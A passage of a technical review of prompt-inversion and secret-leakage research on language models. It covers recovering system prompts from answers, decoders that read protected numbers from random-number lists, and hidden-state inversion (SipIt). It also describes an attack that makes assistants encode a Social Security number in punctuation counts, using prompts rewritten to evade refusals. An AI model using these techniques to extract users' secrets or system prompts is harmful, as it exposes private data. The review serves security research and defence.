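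DORY usually beat a version of Logit2Text retrained on only 5,000 examples. On Llama 2 Chat, Logit2Text needed about 40,000 examples to match DORY on two of the three collections. DORY is therefore most useful to an attacker who cannot collect much training data.

### Reusing the target model

In November 2025, Ye and colleagues introduced Inv²A, a method that uses the target model to write the reconstruction. Simply giving the answer back to the model works poorly, producing a BLEU score of 4.75 with GPT-2. Inv²A instead trains a T5 encoder to turn the answers into vectors, which the target model takes as input in place of ordinary token vectors. The target model's weights stay fixed.

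Training has two phases. The first brings the encoder's vectors for different answers to the same prompt closer together and pushes those for different prompts apart. The second trains the encoder and a layer connecting it to the target model to recover the true prompts. Training each inverter took three hours on eight GPUs. The attacker needs a copy of the target model's weights because that model generates the reconstruction.

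The main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, with 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each collection. For user prompts, the table averages the results over eight collections. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic system prompts used here, and the attacker had answers to eight questions about each.

| Hidden prompt | Method | Exact match (%) | Token F1 | BLEU | Approved by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
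| User prompts | output2prompt | 4.0 | 60.2 | 35.3 | 59.5 |
| User prompts | Inv²A | 10.4 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 74.5 |
| System prompts | output2prompt | 0.0 | 49.9 | 21.3 | 79.2 |
| System prompts | Inv²A | 0.4 | 53.3 | 24.3 | 94.2 |

Of Inv²A's 500 reconstructed system prompts, 94% passed an evaluation by GPT-4o, but only two (0.4%) were exact. Inv²A's clearest advantage is that it matched output2prompt with 20% to 30% as much training data. Ye and colleagues also tried the trained encoder with four other target models. It exactly recovered between 0.8% and 6.3% of Anthropic's prompts, which differed from the training data.

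Making the answers more random gave limited protection. In one test, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowered Inv²A's BLEU score from 35 to 30. Adding noise inside the target model worked better, but the setting Ye and colleagues considered a reasonable compromise also lowered the BLEU score of the model's own answers by about 8%.

### Is previous-token prediction nearly exact?

In July 2026, Suhail and colleagues claimed "near-exact" reconstruction of a prompt from a single answer. Their method, previous-token prediction, trains a model to write backwards. The model reads the answer from the last token to the first, then continues into the prompt, predicting it token by token from the end.

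The inverter has Qwen3-0.6B's architecture but starts with random weights. To train it, the researchers had the target model generate a 256-token text from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then reversed the texts. Each round uses newly generated texts, totaling about 38 million tokens, and takes about an hour on one A100 GPU. The researchers then trained the inverter on 400 ShareGPT prompts and the target's answers to them.

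The test used only 100 other prompts from the same ShareGPT sample, all about 25 to 30 tokens long, and included no system prompts. The table compares the results with those of the best of three versions of output2prompt.

| Target | Method | "Exact" | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Chat | Previous-token prediction | 64.8 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | Previous-token prediction | 35.1 | 33.1 | 40.6 |
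| Llama 2 7B Chat | Previous-token prediction | 17 | 12 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Chat | output2prompt | 25.4 | 21.0 | 40.6 |

The "Exact" column cannot be the share of prompts recovered without error, although Suhail and colleagues define it that way. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 must be at least as high as the share of exact matches, but it is lower in every row. With 100 test prompts, a single run should also give a whole percentage, but the unrounded figure for Qwen3 Chat is 64.77. The scores may give credit for each token in the right position. In that case, the inverter recovered at most 65% of the prompts in full. Many other reconstructions seem to have been very close, since a large group of scores is near the maximum.

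The choice of training prompts also mattered more than Suhail and colleagues suggest. They say that the inverter learns to invert from the synthetic texts, and that the 400 ShareGPT prompts mainly help with formatting. When they replaced those prompts with 30,000 instructions from another collection, the BLEU score on ShareGPT prompts was only 25.8, compared with 63.1 for Qwen3 Chat in the main test. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of prompt to expect should therefore do much worse than the main test suggests.

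Previous-token prediction recovers more of the wording than output2prompt, but not more of the meaning. Its cosine similarity, which measures closeness in meaning, was 86, compared with 89 for output2prompt.

Suhail and colleagues also gave the reconstructed prompts to the target model and compared the new answers with the original ones. The new answers had an "Exact" score of 61.8, close to the reconstructed prompts' own score of 64.8. This suggests that the method's good average comes mostly from prompts it recovered word for word. Its other reconstructions can be far from the original. In one example, the true prompt asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors, and the reconstruction asked about a product that was "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier".

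The evidence supports near-exact recovery of many short questions when the attacker can train on the same small model and similar prompts, but it does not show that this works for system prompts or arbitrary models. Skapars and colleagues also conclude that no existing method reliably recovers an input from the output text alone.

### Which secrets are at risk

Recovering the meaning is enough to expose a private subject. If someone asks a chatbot about treating an illness, a reconstruction that names the illness reveals the private fact even if every other word is wrong. Recovering the meaning is also enough to expose an application whose value lies in its general design. For passwords, random keys, separators and canaries, the attacker needs the exact characters.

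An inverter can recover an unusual string if the answer repeats it. One ShareGPT prompt was a request for help with a Pinterest campaign for a brand called Semilac. The answer mentioned the brand, and previous-token prediction reproduced the prompt's only sentence exactly, then added a question that wasn't in the prompt. A random string that never appears in an answer is much harder to recover.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of an assistant that acts as a historian until the user enters the word "CHANGE", and then becomes a technology forecaster. Without the keyword, their method would recover only the historian's instructions. To see why more answers would not help, let $x$ and $x'$ be two prompts that differ only in the keyword. After $n$ independently sampled answers, the odds between them are

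$$\frac{P(x \mid y_1,\ldots,y_n)}{P(x' \mid y_1,\ldots,y_n)} = \frac{P(x)}{P(x')} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x')}$$

If the keyword has no effect on ordinary answers, every ratio in the product is 1, and the attacker learns nothing about the keyword no matter how many answers they collect.

In a real model, the keyword probably changes the probabilities slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model could calculate the ratios and add up the evidence, but might need a great many answers. If each answer provided 0.001 bits on average, 10 bits would take about 10,000 answers. An instruction to protect a secret can change the answers much more, which makes decoders for protected numbers possible.

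## Does a model that refuses to reveal a secret still leak it?

A model can leak a secret that it refuses to reveal. Fairoze and colleagues put a random number in the system prompts of eight commercial models, with an instruction never to reveal it. When they asked for the number directly, the models refused all 160 requests. When they asked for lists of random numbers instead, most of the models gave lists that depended on the secret, and a trained program could often work out the secret from them. Fairoze and colleagues use the term "inadvertent context leakage" for cases like this, where a model's ordinary answers carry information about hidden text that it never states.

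One proposed explanation is suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a value tends to produce it less often than expected by chance. The secret can then be detected because it is unusually rare in the output.

### Finding a digit by its absence

Suppose a model has to keep the digit 7 secret. A user asks for random digits, and the model draws each one from the other nine with equal probability. With enough draws, the user can identify the secret as the digit that never appears.

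A given non-secret digit, such as 4, is still missing after $n$ draws with probability $(8/9)^n$, which is about 9% after 20 draws. On average, 0.85 of the nine non-secret digits are still missing at that point, and the secret is the only missing digit in about 36% of cases.

When $j$ innocent digits are still missing, each draw produces one of them with probability $j/9$, so the next new digit takes $9/j$ draws on average. Adding these up gives the average number of draws until all nine have appeared:

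$$9\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx 25$$

For a four-digit secret, there are 9,999 other values, and by the same calculation the user would need about 98,000 draws to see them all, or about 4,900 answers at 20 numbers per answer. Stopping early doesn't help much, since about 37% of those values would still be missing after 10,000 draws, leaving some 3,700 candidates. An eight-digit secret would take about 1.9 billion draws.

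Real models' choices are also far from uniform. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), for example, a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10 picked 7 in 97% of cases.

In the same paper, when asked for a number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of requests. When 42 was forbidden, it answered 37 in 52% of requests. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) also reports a preference for 42, which probably arises because the number is common in training data.

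A model's habit of favoring certain numbers can help or hinder an attacker who is looking for the number it avoids. If a model that usually picks 42 picks 37 instead, that single answer is evidence that 42 is the secret. But the absence of 83 is weak evidence if the model rarely picks 83 anyway.

### A decoder trained on planted secrets

Fairoze and colleagues describe the attack as a game with three steps:

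1. A challenger picks a model and a context, which contains the secret.
2. The attacker sends one or more prompts from a permitted set and receives an answer to each.
3. The attacker answers a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether the secret's first digit is even.

The attacker wins if the answer is right. Four such questions are enough to identify one of ten digits.

If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the attacker's best strategy is to compare how probable the model's responses would be under each answer, and pick the answer that makes them more probable. The same comparison gives the odds between two prompts that differ only in a keyword. The attacker estimates these probabilities by planting known secrets in system prompts for the same public model and recording its responses, which gives each response a correct label. Only the model's provider sees these requests,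 and the victim sees just the few that the attacker sends later.

Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models as decoders because no one could list the probability of every possible answer. Most were versions of Qwen-2.5-1.5B that read an answer and output a probability for each of the ten possible digits at each position in the secret. For each target model and secret length, the researchers drew 1,000 random secrets, collected ten answers per secret to each of 18 prompts, and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing. Identical decoders trained on shuffled secrets did almost no better than chance, so the training procedure did not create the signal.

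They also built an adaptive version that recovers one digit at a time. It requests about 100 four-digit numbers to predict the secret's first digit, then requests numbers that start with that digit to predict the second, and so on. Once it has the first three digits, only ten numbers fit the request, so the last step is the same as the one-digit problem.

This helps with the last digit, but it can't explain how the decoder finds the first. Suppose that a model avoids only the exact secret and draws uniformly from the other $m-1$ permitted values. Each draw then reveals at most

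$$\log_2 \frac{m}{m-1}$$

bits about the secret. The table applies this to a four-digit number.

| Digits already known | Permitted values | Bits per draw | Most that 100 draws can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.014 bits |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.14 bits |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0145 | 1.45 bits |
| 3 | 10 | 0.152 | 3.32 bits, the whole last digit |

Each digit carries 3.32 bits, so if a model avoided only the secret itself, the first two digits would stay almost completely hidden. The decoders recovered them anyway, which means the models must distort their numbers more broadly, perhaps by avoiding many numbers that begin like the secret or by favouring certain replacements. The attacker doesn't need to understand the distortion, because the decoder learns whatever pattern a particular model produces.

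### Results on eight models

The best decoders identified one-digit secrets correctly every time on six of the eight models, 99% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast, and 37% of the time on GPT-5.4 nano. For two-digit secrets, they recovered every secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 94% and 99.5% of individual digits from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.

The adaptive decoder recovered 82% of four-digit secrets in full from Claude Opus 4.6, while fixed prompts recovered 44%. A blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed prompts also recovered 44%, but the adaptive decoder recovered only 23%.

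The best result for an eight-digit secret was 41% of digits recovered, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is about 3.3 of the eight digits, compared with 0.8 for guessing, so an attacker would rarely have the complete number. The first digit was much easier to recover than the rest. The best decoder always got it right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 93% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Fairoze and colleagues class Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano as resistant because neither leaked above chance at four digits or more. Their first-digit results suggest that Grok 4.1 Fast is less resistant than that, since its best first-digit accuracy for eight-digit secrets was over 30%. GPT-5.4 nano reached 19%, which could be luck. All of these scores are for the best combination of prompt, decoder and number of queries, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

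The perfect two-digit scores don't show that the decoder could read a new value, because every value in the test set had also appeared in training. The test is still a fair one of the threat, since there are only 100 two-digit numbers and a real attacker can train on all of them. In a separate test with ten two-digit values left out of training, a decoder got 70% of digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% on Claude Opus 4.6. The 82% result for four digits is stronger evidence that a decoder can read new values, because none of the adaptive decoder's test values were in its training data.

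The attack is affordable. At August 2026 prices, collecting 10,000 answers to train a two-digit decoder cost $134 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The adaptive four-digit attack needed 200,000 training requests, which cost about $5,000 for Opus and $11,400 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker pays once per model and can then use the decoder against many users. But the attacker must know which model the victim uses and how many digits the secret has, since each decoder outputs a fixed number of digits.

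### Which answers carry the signal

Models leaked the most when asked for lists or tables of numbers with as many digits as the secret. When the secret had two digits, requests for recipes, trivia quizzes and other open-ended content produced no detectable leakage on any model. To recover the secret, someone who only receives emails from an assistant would therefore have to get it to send lists of random numbers, which looks harmless but is unusual.

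Another experiment suggests that ordinary answers may leak secrets too. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 real requests that people had sent to chatbots and tried to recover a one-digit secret from the answers. They first removed every digit from the answers, so the decoder could use only features such as length, style and meaning. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A decoder based on meaning was right 61% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, and one based on length was right 41% of the time on GPT-5.4.

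These results are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where open-ended requests did not leak the secret. The shorter secret may explain part of the difference. The test also had only 80 cases, and all ten possible secrets had appeared in training.

### Is suppression the cause?

Fairoze and colleagues measure suppression for an $N$-digit secret as

$$S = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

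where $P(\text{secret})$ is the secret's share of the $N$-digit numbers that the model produces. A score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance would predict, and 1 means it never appears. With two-digit secrets, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so the secret made up about 0.37% of its numbers instead of 1%.

Models that suppressed more also leaked more. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.95 across the eight models. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

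$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With eight models, a correlation of 0.95 means the two rankings are the same except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation this strong, positive or negative, would occur about once in 900 times.

But most of the agreement comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Among the three models that Fairoze and colleagues count as leaky in this analysis, the correlation falls to 0.50. Any ordering of three models gives a correlation at least that far from zero, so this is no evidence either way. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secrets slightly less than GPT-5.4, yet leaked more. The amount of suppression may separate models that leak from those that don't without determining how much they leak.

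More direct evidence comes from tests in which the context contained several numbers and the model had to protect one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced it. Telling a model to protect a number evidently changes how often the model produces it.

Fairoze and colleagues add that their decoder recovered the protected number, but its guesses matched the other numbers no more often than chance. This doesn't rule out that the other numbers leak too, because they had trained the decoder to find the protected one. To test for that, they would have to train a decoder to look for the other numbers.

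The extra numbers also made the attack harder against some models. When the secret was one line in a user's memory file and the context contained a biography full of other numbers, the decoder recovered 60% of two-digit secrets from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 3% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% from GPT-5.4.

### The wording of the instruction

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful instruction could make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder for each model on one standard instruction, then tested it on four others. The table gives the percentage of digits recovered from two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

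| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short sentence | Memory file marked confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 70 | 69 | 66 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each leaked most under the longest and strictest policy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about the same amount under every wording. Each figure is based on only ten different secrets, so small differences mean little.

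The low scores on the right don't prove that a casual instruction is safe. The decoder wasn't trained on answers produced under those instructions, so it may have relied on the wrong pattern. In the experiment with several numbers, the decoder recovered 23% of complete secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 32% from GPT-5.4 when the secret was in a memory file with few other numbers. An attacker who trains a decoder on the right kind of context might therefore succeed where the transferred decoder failed. A casual instruction may also give less protection against someone who asks for the secret directly.

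The attack seems to require an instruction that identifies the protected value. Fairoze and colleagues say that a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to suppress, so the decoder has nothing to read.

Their experiment with OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model with published versions from several stages of training, only partly supports this explanation. With two-digit secrets, an attacker starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The decoder reduced this to 2.91 bits for the base model and 1.37 bits for the fully trained model. The larger leak after training fits the idea that better instruction-following leads to more suppression. But the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, already leaked more than half of the information, so some of the leak may have another cause, such as a tendency to repeat numbers from the context.

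### Secret words

The digit experiments come from a single study, and no independent replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by October 2026. xAI retired both Grok models in May, so nobody can exactly repeat the experiments on them. However, independent evidence supports the broader claim.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but one story written with the secret "lighthouse" described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A second model read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given word. For five of the seven models, it chose correctly 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

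These models wrote stories that were closer to the secret, rather than suppressing it. When Holtzman and West told them to avoid anything associated with the word, accuracy fell to between 9% and 30% for six of the seven, well below chance. Their stories were now less like the secret than an unrelated story, so an attacker who knew about the instruction could do well by picking the story that seemed less related to the secret.

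One of their examples closely resembles the case of the missing digit. Under the stricter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper", but it set the story for "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. This is only one story, but an attacker who knew the model's habits could have noticed that the lighthouse was missing.

The stricter instruction still protected the exact word fairly well. Without a list of candidates, the guessing model named the secret within 20 attempts in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stricter one. Dropping the instruction would not help either, since the matching test was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models tested when there was no request for secrecy.

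The kind of answer also mattered. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell the same joke whatever the secret was. Small models leaked little or nothing. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no effect, while accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter version was 84%. This supports the suggestion by Fairoze and colleagues that more capable models leak more. Their own evidence is fragile, because the relationship they found between chatbot rankings and the variety of digits produced is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is removed.

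*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* describes a separate attack that uses harmless queries and a weaker model as a stand-in for the target. It reports success rates of up to 80% on models that process both images and text when the attacker sees only their answers. This supports the idea that hidden context affects answers to harmless queries, but the paper doesn't test suppression of protected digits.

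### Traces of a user's memories

Some assistants store facts about a user and add them to the context of later requests. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether someone reading an email written by such an assistant could tell that a particular memory was in its input. They used CIMemories, which *Loose Lips* (2026) describes as 10 invented user profiles with an average of 147 personal facts each, and 49 tasks per profile, such as writing to a landlord or an employer.

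Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 memories belonging to one user and trained a classifier to tell from the model's answers which memories had been included. For comparison, they asked another language model to identify memories that each answer stated explicitly.

The trained classifier detected 64% of the memories that were present, but also gave a false alarm for 32% of those that were absent. The comparison model detected 8%, with false alarms for 2.4%. With its threshold adjusted to the same 2.4% false-alarm rate, the trained classifier detected 14%, which is 1.7 times as many as the comparison model but still a small share of the total.

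In one example, Claude wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in a user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both methods detected that memory. Only the trained classifier detected a memory the email didn't mention, that the user had read two books about adoption. The averages are better evidence than this single detection, because the classifier also wrongly detects about a third of absent memories.

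At these error rates, the method would be poor at finding rare facts. If one user in 100 had a certain illness, only about 2% of the classifier's positive answers at the usual threshold would be correct. The attacker also has to know which memory to look for, because the method tests for a specific fact and doesn't reconstruct unknown ones.

The measure also counts cases where using a memory was appropriate. For example, the days in court are relevant to an email about productivity. A stricter test would include only memories that are irrelevant to the task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that CIMemories lacks many of the labels marking which facts are appropriate to share, and that some of its memories make sense only alongside others. The missing labels don't affect a test of whether a memory was included, but removing one memory could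 change how the model interprets another.

### Making the model encode the secret

An attacker can instruct the model to leave a trace of the secret in its reply, instead of looking for accidental traces. Fairoze and colleagues tried this on personal assistants whose context contained an invented nine-digit Social Security number. The attacker's message asked the assistant to encode the first digit as the number of times a certain punctuation mark appeared in its reply. A follow-up asked for the other eight digits in the same way. The attacker then only had to count the marks and didn't need a trained decoder.

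The researchers trained a small language model to rewrite the first message so that the assistant would not refuse it, rewarding versions that produced the correct count. They tested ten numbers at seven context sizes, from no additional text to 256,000 tokens of other personal information. In a control test, each assistant received about 350 direct requests for the number, and neither revealed it.

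| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First digit recovered | 68 of 70 (97%) | 62 of 70 (89%) |
| Other eight recovered after the first | 52 of 68 (76%) | 29 of 62 (47%) |
| All nine recovered | 52 of 70 (74%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |
| Number also appeared in plain text | 69 of 70 (99%) | 0 of 70 |

Longer contexts did not reliably protect the number. Once the first digit was known, the success rate for recovering the rest on Claude fell from 92% with contexts of up to 16,000 tokens to 57% with contexts of at least 64,000. Over the same change in length, the rate on Gemini rose from 41% to 53%.

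As the last row of the table shows, Claude almost always wrote out the number while working out how to encode it, so an attacker who could read that text would not need to count punctuation marks. Only the Gemini results show a model transmitting the number without ever stating it. A filter looking for nine-digit numbers in everything the models wrote would have caught nearly all of the attacks on Claude and none of those on Gemini.

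## What can be recovered from a model's internal states?

An attacker who has a copy of the model and the hidden states for an input can often recover that input exactly. This works even for random strings, because the attacker can test each possible token against the observed state without knowing what people usually write.

### Who can see hidden states?

The attacks in this section matter to parties that can see a model's internal states but not the prompt. Ordinary users see only the answer, and a host that runs the whole model already has the prompt. The most common case is distributed inference, also called collaborative inference. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which the user runs the first layers and every later participant receives the hidden states for all positions of the prompt.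 Participants usually have the model's weights too, because these systems mostly run open models. When a phone runs the early layers and a cloud server runs the rest, the server is in the same position.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds two more observers. One is an outside auditor, who may receive hidden states to detect false statements or attempts to get around safety training. The other is the owner of a machine that runs some of a model's layers inside a trusted execution environment (an area of the hardware that the owner cannot read) and the rest outside it.

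### Why different prompts give different states

A function is injective if no two inputs give the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, are "almost surely" injective. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the final hidden state at the last position of a prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$, then with probability one

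$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the developer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution and trains the model for a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every operation in the model must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU does not, because its graph has a corner at zero.

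For any two prompts, consider the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the weights:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A point chosen at random has no chance of landing in such a set, just as it has no chance of landing on a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which $D$ is not zero. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that pass this token's vector through the model almost unchanged. If the prompts differ only earlier, the researchers choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.

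There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that cause any collision still has measure zero. Training is almost certain not to move the weights onto this set, because a gradient step cannot flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none. Except at a set of points with measure zero, the step only stretches and bends regions.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. Their threshold for a collision was a distance below 0.000001. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

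### What "almost surely" leaves out

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. With enough possible prompts, rounding must cause collisions. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, which take up 65,536 bits if each entry has 16. Each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 adds roughly 17 bits to the number of possible prompts. Beyond

$$\frac{65{,}536}{16.97} \approx 3{,}862$$

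tokens, there are more prompts than possible last states, so some prompts must share one. Almost all of these prompts would be gibberish, and the calculation does not suggest that two ordinary texts will collide.

The effect of rounding also depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. The closest states were 1.5 to 5 times further apart than at full precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the hidden states and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. These results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that can still compute its states precisely, whereas rounding the states removes the digits that distinguish them.

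Even without a collision, two states may be too close to tell apart in practice. In von Strauss's tests, the prompt pairs that were hardest to separate became even harder to separate as the context grew. In a long prompt, a little noise might therefore hide the difference that a short key makes.

The theorem also doesn't cover written answers, because picking a single token discards nearly all the information in the last hidden state. The prompts "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 3 + 1?" have different hidden states, but the answer to both can be "4". The word "invertible" in the paper's title therefore refers only to recovering the prompt from hidden states.

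The uniqueness of a prompt's last hidden state does not provide a practical way to find the prompt. An attacker who has that state, or the full set of logprobs that determines it, could in theory run every possible prompt and compare the results, but for 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this would take about $10^{94}$ runs.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt algorithm avoids this search by using the hidden states at every position. The state at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so an attacker who already knows the earlier tokens only has to find the token at $t$.

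In an invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". Each internal state has two entries, and the attacker has observed (0.8, 0.1) at position 1 and (0.4, 0.7) at position 2.

| Position | Known prefix | State if next token is a | State if next token is b | State if next token is c | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.5, 0.3) | a |
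| 2 | a | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.7) | (−0.1, 0.5) | b |

The attacker first runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" separately. Only "a" gives the observed state, so it must be the first token. The attacker then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" gives the second observed state. This takes at most six runs, compared with nine for trying every two-token prompt. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, SipIt tests at most $T|V|$ candidates instead of $|V|^T$, so a 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most about a million tests.

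SipIt can work even when the observed states are slightly inexact. If $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between any two candidates' states at a position, the attacker finds the right token as long as the error in the observed state is less than $\Delta/2$, because the observed state is then still closest to the true candidate's state. At position 2 in the example, $\Delta$ is about 0.54, so SipIt can tolerate errors below about 0.27.

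SipIt rarely has to try the whole vocabulary because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to test first. The gradients show how a change in the input would bring the computed state closer to the observed one. On 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token correctly in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing candidates in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all of the 10-token prompts, averaging 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama. It tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

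A tenth of the GPT-2 prompts were random sequences of tokens, and SipIt recovered these too, so random keys are also vulnerable. An attacker who knows the text before a key can start the search at the key's first token. For a ten-token key from a vocabulary of 32,000, like those in SudoLM, the attacker has to test at most 320,000 candidate tokens, compared with about $10^{45}$ candidate keys when guessing the whole key at once.

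SipIt's main limitation is that it needs the states at every position the attacker wants to recover. A participant in collaborative inference has these states, but an auditor who receives only the last state does not. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from a single state to future work.

### A gradient-based search on GPT-2

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski also recover one token at a time from the states at every position, but they search over arbitrary input vectors before testing real tokens. For each position, they run GPT-2 small on the tokens recovered so far, followed by an arbitrary vector, and repeatedly adjust that vector to reduce the difference between the computed and observed states. They then test the real tokens whose vectors are closest to the result and keep the first one that reproduces the observed state,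 or the closest one if none does.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested prompts of 10 tokens from a large collection of web pages. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra adjustments probably contributed more, since they recovered about 84% in another test with 2,000 adjustments and only 2,000 candidates.

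SipIt is the better attack. On the same 100 prompts, it recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the gradient-based method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

The study is more useful for showing how an attacker can detect failures without seeing the true prompt. After choosing each token, the attacker runs the model on the recovered text and measures the difference between the computed and observed states. For a correct recovery, the total difference stays near $10^{-11}$. A wrong token makes the total jump, and it keeps rising because the model computes all later states from the wrong text. By the end of a prompt, the total is about ten orders of magnitude larger for an incorrect recovery than for a correct one. SipIt includes a similar check, since it accepts a token only if its state matches the observed one.

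Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary language, because most errors involved common words and punctuation, but they did not test passwords separately. Tokens that begin with a space accounted for 417 of 542 errors (77%), but most words in English text begin with such a token in GPT-2, so the figure may largely reflect how common these tokens are.

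### Larger models and imperfect access

Attacks on larger models recover most of a prompt, though not always all of it. Qu and colleagues split Llama-65B among four participants and let the last one attack. The attack recovered 88.4% of tokens in a collection of airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. It still recovered 85.4% when the user had privately fine-tuned the model and each participant knew only its own part of the changes.

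Later layers offer little protection. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 of 87. This attack used the model's weights. An attacker without them can train an inverter on the hidden states of other texts, and this method reached a token F1 of 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how a participant can collect the training data by sending its own texts through the system and recording the states that reach its layers.

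Adding noise to the hidden states is the obvious defence, but it also disrupts the model's computation. When Qu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, their attack still recovered 79.5% of tokens. Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including rounding and noise, against their attack that doesn't use the model's weights. None stopped the attack without making the model much less useful.

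Some private-inference schemes shuffle the hidden states before showing them to the party doing the computation. According to *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), these schemes rely on the number of possible orders, which is about $10^{13{,}000}$ for a vector of 4,096 entries. But shuffling does not change the values, so an attacker could sort the observed vector and each candidate's vector before comparing them. *Hidden No More* reports nearly perfect recovery of prompts from the hidden states of several open-weight models, and its attack still worked against various forms of shuffling and noise.

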